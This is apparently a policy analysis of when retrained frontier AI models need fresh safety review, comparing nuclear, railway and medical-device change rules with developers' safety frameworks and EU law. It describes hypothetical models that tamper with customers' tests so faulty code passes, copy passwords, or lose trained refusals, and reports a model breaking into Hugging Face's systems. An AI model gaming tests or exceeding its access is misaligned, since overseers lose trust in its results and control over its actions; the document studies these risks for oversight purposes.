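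### More of the same risk, or a new one

The first four criteria compare amounts, though the rule gives no figure for "minimal". The fifth and sixth concern kinds of accident and malfunction, so the size of the increase does not matter. That makes sense, because an accident missing from the safety report has no earlier estimate to compare with.

The distinction is useful for a model whose risk nobody has estimated, because a developer can often describe a new kind of failure before it can measure how likely that failure is. Suppose the review of version 1 covered users asking for malware and the model copying passwords, but not the model altering a customer's tests so that faulty software passes. If the extra training rewarded such tampering, the developer could see without a failure rate that version 2 might fail in a way nobody had reviewed.

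The nuclear industry reads these two criteria less literally. Under industry guidance that the NRC quotes, an accident of a different type counts only if it is as likely as the accidents already in the safety report. Without such a limit, any accident an engineer could imagine would require an amendment. But the limit makes likelihood matter again, so a developer that adopted it could dismiss the tampering only with evidence that it was rarer than the failures in version 1's review. If those failures occurred less than once in a hundred tasks, the 300 clean trials would not be enough, even if they had checked for tampering.

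The eighth criterion is meant to prevent an operator from making a worse plant look unchanged by analysing it more generously. The operator may alter the method in its safety report only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and it may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. AI developers know this problem well. Testers change their methods all the time, often for good reasons such as better tools. A developer could follow the spirit of the criterion by retesting version 1 with the new method before comparing the two versions.

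The rule has a weakness that matters more for AI models than for power plants. It treats each change as part of the safety report as soon as the change is evaluated, so the operator compares the next change with the already modified plant. None of the eight criteria covers the combined effect of successive minimal increases. If ten updates in a row each made some failure 10% more frequent, that failure would end up about 2.6 times as frequent.

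### Digital controls without failure rates

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of similar valves. Software, which does not wear out, fails when it meets conditions its designers did not foresee, and engineers may learn little about those conditions from its past running time. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, stated in an older guideline on digital upgrades that there were no consensus methods for precisely estimating the failure probabilities of software-based equipment.

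The difficulty is greatest where a plant relies on duplicate equipment. Suppose either of two pumps can do a job, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. If every failure comes from a bug in a program that both pumps' controllers run, both may fail once in 1,000 attempts. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Frontier models are very exposed to it, because every copy of a model has the same weights. If a developer used one copy of a retrained model to monitor another, both could have the same fault.

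The NRC lets operators address such failures with a qualitative assessment, a reasoned argument that the likelihood of failure is "sufficiently low". This means that the failure is much less likely than those the safety report considers, such as the breakdown of a single component, and about as likely as common-cause failures that the report leaves out, such as design flaws and calibration errors. The operator therefore has to rank the new failure among familiar ones, which is easier than calculating its probability. If the argument succeeds, the change passes criteria 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the evaluation can leave out the effects of the failure, which it would otherwise have to consider.

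The argument draws on three kinds of evidence:

- Design attributes are features that prevent or limit failure. Examples are self-testing, a timer that works independently of the software, and a device simple enough to test thoroughly.
- The quality of the design process depends on experienced software engineers, recognised standards, and controlled procedures for testing and for making changes.
- Operating experience counts if the equipment behind it has a substantially similar architecture and runs under substantially similar conditions.

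The NRC always expects the first two. Good operating experience can usually make up for weakness in either, and a device's simplicity and high testability may make up for a lack of operating experience.

The guidance also contains an optional six-step failure analysis. The operator describes which functions the change adds, removes or combines, then compares how the old and new equipment can fail, whether by breaking down or by performing unwanted actions. The operator then judges whether the new equipment is at least as reliable as the old. If it is not, the operator considers changing the design or relying on existing backups. Finally, the operator documents the reasoning and applies it to the eight criteria.

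Operators can probably make some changes in this way without prior approval, such as replacing old relays with digital ones. The NRC wants closer review of changes that connect separate systems or make them share resources. Operators must document their judgements well enough for an independent third party to verify them. This requirement followed NRC inspections that found operators' evaluations inconsistent and poorly documented, even though the industry had been using endorsed guidance since 2002.

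### How version 2 would fare

Version 2 does badly on design attributes because it is complex and no set of tests could cover more than a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. Some of the safeguards around it do better. For example, a filter on outgoing network traffic has a definite function, and the developer can test it separately from the model.

The developer can document its training process thoroughly, but that does not make the result predictable. The developer also cannot rely much on operating experience from version 1, because a little retraining can undo most of a model's refusals. The two versions can therefore behave very differently, even though they share an architecture and most of their training and so seem to have the similarity that the NRC asks for.

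Attackers weaken the argument further. An engineer assessing accidents can reasonably be reassured if a dangerous combination of inputs is rare in normal operation, but people who want to misuse a model search for such combinations.

The developer therefore couldn't honestly call the likelihood of failure sufficiently low. It could still take the other course in the NRC's guidance, which is to assume that the failure happens and work out its effects. For version 2, the developer would assume that the model tries to copy passwords, then check whether anything outside the model would stop it or limit the damage. The developer wouldn't need a failure rate for this, but it would need safeguards that wouldn't fail for the same reason as the model.

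The NRC allows an operator to weigh the good and bad effects of a change together only if they are interdependent, and this rule also carries over to AI models. If version 2 refused more requests for help with fraud but fewer requests for malware, the improvement on fraud would not offset the decline on malware.

Developers should be cautious about citing this guidance to justify a light review of a retrained model. The NRC did not write it for replacements of the reactor protection system, which shuts down the reactor in an emergency, because these would probably raise additional considerations. A model's trained refusals are more like that system than like a relay in a cooling unit, and retraining changes the weights they depend on.

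The nuclear rules are still developing. In 2020, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, incorporated the guidance into a new appendix on digital changes (NEI 2020). According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the NRC endorsed a different industry method in June 2026 as an acceptable alternative to the eight criteria. The newer Part 53 of the regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has a parallel test that includes a limit on any decrease in defence in depth (the use of several layers of protection). That criterion may suit AI models better than a question about accident frequency, because a developer can test refusals, filters and monitoring one at a time and see whether an update has weakened any of them.

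### Six criteria for railway changes

European railways have a method for handling accumulating changes. It is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which has applied since 2015 and covers technical, operational and organisational changes. *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, a page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), still presents it as the method to follow. Whoever proposes a change first considers whether it affects safety. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. A significant change must go through a full risk management process with an independent assessor. For any other change, the proposer only has to document the reasons for the decision.

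The regulation gives six criteria for this judgement. Failure consequence is the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for barriers outside it. For version 2 this might be a break-in at a customer's company, unless restrictions on the model's network access would prevent one. Novelty includes what is new to the organisation as well as to the industry, so a developer's first round of reinforcement learning on long tasks would count even if its competitors had done it many times. Complexity is harder to apply to a model, because the training procedure may be easy to describe yet can alter weights throughout the network.

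Monitoring and reversibility are easier to judge, because they depend less on understanding the model. The proposer considers whether it could monitor the changed system and intervene, and whether it could go back to the old one. A developer that runs version 2 on its own servers can watch how people use it and restore version 1 if something goes wrong, although that would not undo the leak of any passwords the model had already revealed. If customers have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot monitor their copies or replace them with version 1.

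The sixth criterion, additionality, requires the proposer to take into account all recent safety-related changes to the system that it had judged not significant. If version 2 were the fourth small update since the last full review, the developer would have to judge all four together, comparing version 2 with the model that was last fully reviewed as well as with the latest release. Developers could adopt this rule easily, since they would only have to keep the old model and its test results.

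The regulation has no scoring system for combining the six criteria, so two competent developers could disagree about whether version 2 was a significant change. A written explanation would let others see where they disagreed without settling who was right.

### Accepting a risk without estimating it

For a significant change, the proposer lists all reasonably foreseeable hazards and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. The European Commission allows three ways of showing this, and the assessor is not allowed to dictate which one the proposer uses.

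The proposer can follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that the railway industry widely recognises as controlling the hazard. If the code covers the hazard, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis. The proposer can also compare the changed system with a reference system that has already proved acceptably safe in use. Explicit risk estimation is compulsory only for hazards that neither method covers. The estimate may be qualitative, so a railway company can lawfully complete the whole process without calculating any probabilities.

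AI developers can make little use of the first method. There are recognised standards for ordinary computer security, such as controlling who has access to the weights, but none for keeping a model's behaviour safe when it is retrained.

Comparison with a reference system looks more promising, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a version of it. The railway version has demanding conditions. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the changed system. Where the two differ, the proposer must show that the changed system is at least as safe or add safety measures.

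Version 1 is the obvious reference for version 2, but it has been in use for only a matter of months, which is long enough to reveal common faults but far too short to show that catastrophes are rare. The operating conditions may also change without the developer doing anything. If version 2 is better at programming, customers may let it run unattended on jobs they would have supervised with version 1.

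The railway regulation defines a "highly improbable" failure as one that occurs at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. Showing with 95% confidence that equipment meets this rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers therefore have to support such a claim mainly with analysis of how the equipment works, and that kind of analysis is not possible with a model's weights.

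Proposers may set aside hazards whose risk is so small that no further safety measure would be reasonable, provided the combined risk of these hazards does not exceed a defined proportion of the overall risk. This limit is a sensible precaution against ignoring many small risks, but an AI developer could only imitate it loosely, because the developer doesn't know the overall risk.

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

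Makers of medical AI software can get a change approved before they make it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how in its non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025). Under this guidance, a maker includes a plan for future changes in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it lists without a new application for each one.

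The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, including how it will manage data, retrain the software and evaluate its performance. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

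For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of skin cancer in photographs might expect to retrain it when new cameras come out. Its plan could name the cameras, specify a test set of photographs with confirmed diagnoses, and set the share of cancers that the retrained software must detect for patients of every skin colour. A retrained version that met these requirements could go on sale without a new application. The plan would not cover retraining the software to diagnose eczema as well. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current guidance also addresses when a modification still needs a new submission.

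King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes the FDA's draft guidance for medical devices in general, which recommends that a change control plan include "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can verify and validate. By that standard, a frontier developer's statement that it will keep improving its model's usefulness and safety would be much too vague.

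### A change plan for version 2

The developer of version 2 could have written such a plan before training began. The plan might have allowed one round of reinforcement learning on coding tasks from named sources, using no more than 5% of the original computation. It could have required a full review if any of the following happened (the figures are invented):

- the refusal rate for any of twenty subjects fell by more than two percentage points
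- more than 1% of a sample of rewarded attempts had tampered with the tests
- the model solved a hacking task that version 1 could not solve

Setting limits this early makes it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result, because it has already written down what would count as one. People have strong reasons to explain bad results away once training is over and the release date is close.

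The limits are useful only if the tests can detect the changes that matter. If the refusal rate for one subject fell from 99% to 97%, version 2 would still have about a 40% chance of refusing every request in a test of 30 harmful requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the developer would need to test each version on roughly 600 requests for that subject, or 12,000 across all twenty subjects. (This assumes independent requests and a one-sided test at the 5% level.) Testing at that scale is practical for short questions that a machine can grade, but hardly for coding tasks that take several hours each.

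A deeper difficulty is that a general-purpose assistant has no fixed set of jobs to test, whereas skin cancer software has one job, and its maker can check the answers against diagnoses. Retraining an assistant can also affect behaviour unrelated to the planned change. For example, a plan for training a model on car advice would probably not have included a test for the bank robbery suggestion in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A plan for a frontier model would need a broad set of tests unrelated to the training, and a rule that any unexplained new behaviour leads to a full review.

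The medical system also depends on the FDA's power to reject a plan. EU and US laws on frontier AI impose duties on developers, but they do not give a regulator the power to approve or reject model updates in advance. A developer can still write a plan and have independent experts examine it, but it would be free to ignore their advice.

### Who checks the first decision

A nuclear operator or railway company that wants to make a change also decides whether the change needs outside scrutiny, which is a conflict of interest. On the railways, an independent assessor reviews the change only if the company judges it significant. Even then, the company usually chooses the assessor, who may be one of its own employees if they meet the requirements for independence. The company can also reject the assessor's conclusions as long as it explains why in writing.

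Regulators mostly check the smaller decisions afterwards. Under the nuclear rule in the eCFR, operators keep a written evaluation of every change they make without an amendment, and they send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The European Commission requires railway companies to summarise their decisions about which changes are significant in an annual safety report.

Such intervals are reasonable for equipment that stays in service for decades. But a frontier developer may replace its main model several times in 24 months, so a screening mistake could carry over into several later models before anyone outside the company heard of it. Someone who does not answer to the team releasing the model would need to check the developer's screening decisions every few weeks. That person should also see the changes that the developer considered too small to evaluate, because nobody else has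 looked at them.

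## When a developer's own policy calls for a new review

AI developers decide whether a changed model needs a new review under policies they write themselves. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counted twelve developers that had published such a policy, usually under a name such as "safety framework". These policies set capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The developer promises to test whether its models have reached these thresholds, and it also needs rules for when to retest an updated model.

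Developers' rules for when to review a model again depend on the amount of training, the time since the last review, the model's measured capability, the conditions in which people will use it, or incidents. Most policies combine several of these. One way to judge a rule is to look for a dangerous change that wouldn't trigger a review and a harmless one that would.

### Counting compute and months

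Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to have one of the most exact rules. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a short preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model did better on automated tests in risky subjects, by an amount equal to "4x or more in Effective Compute".
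- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

The executive in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If a model met neither condition and the executive did not order one, "no further testing [was] necessary".

Despite its name, effective compute measures performance, much like Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain. A fourfold increase is the improvement a developer would get by training the baseline model with four times as much computation.

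However, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during the first large training run, so the measure could easily miss gains from later post-training. Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues measured were large enough to exceed Anthropic's fourfold limit, yet this condition might not have registered them. The six-month condition was meant to fill this gap. Anthropic said it chose calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning. But under this condition, six months of spelling corrections count the same as six months of intensive reinforcement learning. The corrections would trigger a comprehensive assessment of an almost unchanged model, while a model that became much better at hacking after a week of training could go without one for nearly half a year.

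The rule did handle accumulated changes well, whereas the US nuclear rule has no protection against them. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, which might be several releases back. If three updates in a row each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.6, the third would bring the total increase to a factor of about 4.1 and make an assessment due.

Fixed intervals can also lead to rushed tests. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one round of evaluations in 2024 finished three days after its three-month deadline. The company explained that the delay had allowed better elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months. There is a good argument for this, because a poor test is worth little even if it is on time. But a longer interval also allows more untested updates, and OpenAI observed in 2025 that it was releasing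 better models more often than ever.

The South Korean company Naver previously aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. According to Zhu, Naver's 2026 framework replaced this rule with assessments before and after launch, based on context, use and impact. These criteria are sensible, but outsiders can no longer tell from them when the next assessment is due.

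### Anthropic's current rule

Anthropic dropped both of its conditions in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, centers on Risk Reports, the company's published assessments of the risks from its models. They come out every three to six months and "will not be published with each new model release".

Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a single model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish.

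A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, so even an update that looked trivial gets some attention if it is still in use. However, that attention may come months after release. Each report describes the models in use on a certain date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date may not be covered until the next report, up to six months after the first one, so it could be in use for almost seven months before a Risk Report has to cover it.

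The separate analyses are supposed to deal with urgent cases, but Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly". It also compares a new model with all the models it has analysed, including the most capable. If an update made a small, cheap model far more dangerous than its predecessor, the model might still be less capable than the company's best and so need no separate analysis. The comparison point can also move with each release, because a system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's launch, counts as public analysis if it covers the relevant risks. A series of modest gains might then add up without any one of them being significant.

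The comparison also covers only certain risks, namely chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyberattacks are not on the list. (The 2025 policy had at least named cyber operations as a subject for continuing assessment.)

Anthropic could reply that nobody could measure effective compute as precisely as the old number implied. It had described how to measure it as an open research question. In February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. This is a fair defence of using judgement. But under the old policy, a numerical limit set the minimum, and judgement could add reviews but not remove them. The defence doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't have kept that arrangement with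 a rough limit.

### Measuring what the model can do

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ties its rule more directly to capability. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks the company's existing report on safeguards does not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
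- AI agents that substantially extend what such systems can do, including important ones used only inside the company
- significant changes in the conditions under which people use an existing model
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

"Plausible chance" is a good standard for an update because a developer can apply it before any testing and without estimating a probability. It also accounts for how close the model already is to a threshold. A small gain in hacking ability matters more in a model that fell just short of the threshold than in one that fell far short.

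A footnote to the last example, number 6, partly undoes this. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that it has found to be below the High threshold, the resulting model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. High is the lower of the company's two levels. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can, for example, carry out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without human help.

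The footnote is reasonable for most quantized models, since rounding the weights seldom adds ability. It is riskier for fine-tuned models, because the exemption applies even when the original model was just below High and a modest gain could take its descendants over the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this better. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge could set a tighter limit on further training than the usual fourfold one.

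OpenAI also leaves it unclear whether "safety measures" include tests. The footnote belongs to a passage about what to test, so a busy team could easily read it as permission to skip tests. The exemption does not cover models derived from a model rated High or above. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High, so a fine-tuned version of Astra could not rely on the footnote in that area.

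Capability thresholds can also miss a change in propensity. For example, nothing suggests that GPT-4o became more capable when it developed emergent misalignment. OpenAI implicitly assumes that a model below High is unable to cause severe harm, whatever it tends to do. That may be right, since OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the assumption does not cover a model above High, whose safety depends on safeguards such as trained refusals. An update can weaken those safeguards without changing any capability score. OpenAI's main rule does cover this case if the old report on safeguards no longer addresses the risk, but only once someone notices the gap.

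Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) also relies on thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. One of them concerns AI research, and Zhu quotes two earlier wordings of it. In version 2.0, a model reached the level if it could substantially accelerate AI progress, or already had, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 dropped the doubling and covered only models that had "been used" to accelerate progress. Zhu's analysis focuses on the missing number, but the removal of "can" may matter more for updates. Nobody can show before release that a new version has already accelerated anything, so on a literal reading the trigger would always come too late.

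A precise threshold can still work badly. Magic, a smaller developer, set a trigger at a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. Any coding assistant that keeps improving will eventually pass that score, even if it has gained no ability that would help an attacker. Testing many subjects at once creates more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The developer can repeat the tests that exceeded their limits, which takes much less work than starting a full review each time.

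xAI, the developer of Grok, has the vaguest of these rules. Until June 2026, its framework accepted a model for release if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. This was one of the few numerical limits on propensity in any framework, but it was weak, since an update that raised the dishonesty rate from 10% to 45% would have passed. The newer text refers only to "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, so outsiders can no longer check whether an update meets xAI's standard.

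### New conditions of use and incidents

OpenAI's rule also covers changes that involve no training, including "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Measuring compute or training time would not detect any of these changes, and neither would a capability test that leaves out the new tools.

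A rule like this applies only when the developer makes the change. It would not apply if customers began to supervise the model less, or if an outside programmer published better software for running it. OpenAI partly makes up for this by treating any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, and by promising to follow improvements in elicitation and reassess its tests "as needed". The rule could also cover features that are important to the business but irrelevant to safety, such as a new payment system. The word "significant" is supposed to exclude these, so much depends on who interprets it. At OpenAI, an internal safety committee decides unclear cases.

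Using incidents to trigger a new review requires no forecast, and incidents can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's framework commits the company to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. But OpenAI chose its main risk categories partly because the harms would be immediate or irreversible, and a review triggered by such a harm would come too late to prevent it. Near misses and lesser harms are more useful triggers. Some incidents will also lead to unnecessary reviews, for example when users report a way around an updated model's refusals that worked just as well on the old model.

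The developer also has to detect incidents, which can take a lot of computing power. In August 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20%. The model had not yet been released, so a rule that applies only from public release onward would not have covered it.

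OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was applying tougher safeguards when scaling up post-training and stressed that the breach was not the only reason for the changes. The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by September 2026. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of version 2, and Zhu's collection of frameworks contains no later version. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

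### Gains that only a test can reveal

The phrase "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" makes OpenAI's rule for small updates circular. The rule helps decide which updates to test, but the developer has to test an update to learn whether its capability has risen more than expected. Read literally, the rule never requires testing an untested update, because no increase has been shown. Footnote 6 has the same flaw, since a developer that has not checked for changes will seldom have a reason to believe there are any. Anthropic's current policy is open to the same objection, because its separate analyses depend on Anthropic first determining that a model is significantly more capable.

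In practice, developers run ordinary benchmarks before almost every release because they want to sell the update. A large jump in programming scores would be a reason to check hacking ability too. These benchmarks are useful warnings when a dangerous skill grows along with a commercial one. They work less well for a small model marketed for customer service that has picked up some knowledge of biology through distillation from a larger one. Weakened refusals can even look like progress on an ordinary benchmark, because the model refuses fewer harmless requests.

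OpenAI came closer to a solution in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May as an explanation of how the company's practices align with new laws, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI "may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations at appropriate trigger points". OpenAI would use them to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated model report, which is the risk assessment that OpenAI keeps for regulators. Possible trigger points are the release of an updated model and any reason to think that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

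Testing at release removes the circularity, because anyone can recognise a release without knowing what the training did. The test can be brief, since it is only used to decide whether a full review is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer releases 40 updates a year and two of them are dangerous. The brief test detects 80% of dangerous updates and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, the developer would carry out 5.4 full reviews a year instead of 40, and 1.6 of them would concern dangerous updates. The test would also miss a dangerous update about once every two and a half years, so the developer would still need monitoring and a way to withdraw a release.

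OpenAI could build such a test from its "scalable evaluations". These are automated, and the company decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. But OpenAI does not specify which of these evaluations a lighter review would include, or whether that review would also test refusals and honesty.

The larger weakness is the word "may". Zhu ranks the language of commitments in four levels, from strongest to weakest: "must" and "will", "intend" and "aim", "may" and "could", and "recommend". OpenAI's light evaluations are therefore on the third level, and the company could skip them for every update without breaking its own rule. OpenAI could remove the circularity by replacing "may" with "will" and applying the sentence to every updated model.

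OpenAI is firmer about timing. It promises to decide every six months whether to update the reports it keeps under European rules on its most capable models. Further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, or a serious incident, can also make an update to these reports necessary.

### Version 2 under each rule

Whether version 2 needs a new review depends on details that have little to do with its training. Suppose the full review of version 1 was four months ago, version 1 fell short of OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity, and the developer has released no other updates since. The table applies each company's rule to version 2 as if the developer had adopted that rule.

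| Rule | Result for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: fourfold effective compute | Probably no review, because the new training came after the first run |
| Anthropic, 2025: six months of improvements | No review yet, but one would be due in two months |
| Anthropic, 2026: regular Risk Report | Included in a coming report, possibly months after release |
| Anthropic, 2026: separate analysis | Only if the developer judges version 2 significantly more capable |
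| OpenAI, 2025: plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Review if version 1 was close to High |
| OpenAI, 2025: footnote 6 | Exempt, unless the better coding scores count as a reason to suspect a significant gain |
| OpenAI, 2025: changed conditions | No review, because users and safeguards are the same |
| OpenAI, 2026: light evaluation | Allowed at release, but optional |
| Naver, before 2026: quarterly evaluation | Already due |
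| Google DeepMind, version 3.0: acceleration of AI research | No review, because nobody has used version 2 yet |

The developer could find a rule to support almost any decision. Footnote 6, for example, is open to interpretation. A cautious team would treat version 2's better coding scores as a reason to believe that its hacking ability had also increased, and would test for it. A team in a hurry could point out that nobody has measured such an increase, even though this is only because nobody has tested for one.

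None of the rules depends on what the training rewarded. If version 2 had learnt to tamper with tests, this would not raise its effective compute or take it past a capability threshold. The developer could easily add a trigger based on the kind of training, such as a full review after the first use of reinforcement learning on tasks that last several hours, whatever the compute or the scores. This rule would trigger reviews of some harmless training rounds, but the developer could apply it before training began and without any measurement. For other updates, a compulsory light test at release would probably be enough if it covered refusals and unauthorised actions as well as ability.

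### Rules that change without notice

Developers also change the rules, and their own accounts of the changes leave a lot out. Zhu collected the published versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's changelog, marked-up text or announcement. He traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, its trigger or how strongly it bound the developer. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

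Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes; the other four were xAI's, which published none. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. For 64% of these, the account did not give both the commitment and the direction of the change. In 34% it mentioned the commitment, or the general kind of commitment, without the direction, and in the other 30% it did not mention the change at all. The rates depend on the unit counted, and fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

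Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Developers' accounts did not fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. But the shares they did not mention at all were about 33% and 30%, which is no clear difference. Developers therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely rather than omit them more often.

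OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each changed their rules for new reviews. Zhu classed OpenAI's footnote 6 as a silent weakening because none of the twelve items in the framework's changelog mentions it. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the revision that removed the twofold figure. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number. The old text covered models that match the best existing ones, and the new text covers only those that exceed them.

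Anthropic's fourfold trigger was harder to classify. The first round of coding recorded it as removed without notice. On re-examination, Zhu treated the new schedule of Risk Reports as its replacement and changed the verdict to weakened and partially announced. Anthropic's announcement had described the new schedule but had not mentioned that the compute trigger was gone. This reading is defensible, though a regular report on all models is quite different from a test that becomes due when one model improves.

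That single case also shows how much the lower rate depends on judgement. The same re-examination and a later check moved many changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which cut the share with no mention at all from 53% to 30%. The broader rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is safer to rely on.

Language models did much of the coding. A Claude model assisted with the first round, repeated it three times and recoded the disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty. Zhu, who had also written the coding rules, was the only person who coded the changes independently. The two additional models' agreement with Zhu's final verdicts on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was only 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even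 tentative conclusions. Agreement was much higher on whether a change was material and on its direction. All the models came from Anthropic, whose policy supplied two of the twelve pairs, so a check by human coders or another company's models would be useful. Zhu has published the texts and verdicts needed for one.

A developer that applies its policy to an update should therefore record which version of the policy it used and compare it with the version in force at the last full review. If Anthropic had comprehensively assessed a model in January 2026 and continued fine-tuning it, the six-month rule would have required another assessment by July, but the rule no longer existed by then.

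## When the law requires a new assessment

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California enacted a law on frontier models in September 2025. Both require developers to reassess or report on some changed models, regardless of their own policies, but their tests for which ones are very different.

### Why version 2 is still the same model

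The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

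The European Commission enforces these duties, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it interprets them. A model's life begins with its first large training run. Any later development by the same provider, before or after release, is part of that life and does not create a new model. The Commission chose this broad definition because distillation, quantization and weight merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

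Version 2 is therefore legally the same model as version 1, and would be even if the extra training had used five times as much computation as the original training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that the compute threshold above which a modified model counts as new applies only to companies other than the original developer.

The developer's duties still apply to version 2, because providers must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life. The Commission expects ongoing checks, as well as thorough ones at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". Releasing a retrained version looks like such a decision, but the guidelines don't list examples.

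Compute can still matter to the original provider if its model is close to the 10²⁵ FLOP limit, because even a small update could bring the model under the strictest rules for the first time, regardless of how it changed the model's behaviour. For example, if a model took 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, another 5% would bring the total to about 1.03 × 10²⁵. The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the limit or learning that it would.

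### When another company becomes the provider

Different rules apply if a customer retrains the model. In principle, the European Commission treats the customer as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the customer does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, one of two fallback values applies:

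- a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model has systemic risk
- a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², for any other general-purpose model

Suppose version 1 took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a customer, not the developer, carried out the extra 5%:

compute for the change = 0.05 × 2 × 10²⁶ = 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

limit if the customer knows the original figure = 2 × 10²⁶ / 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

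fallback limit = 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

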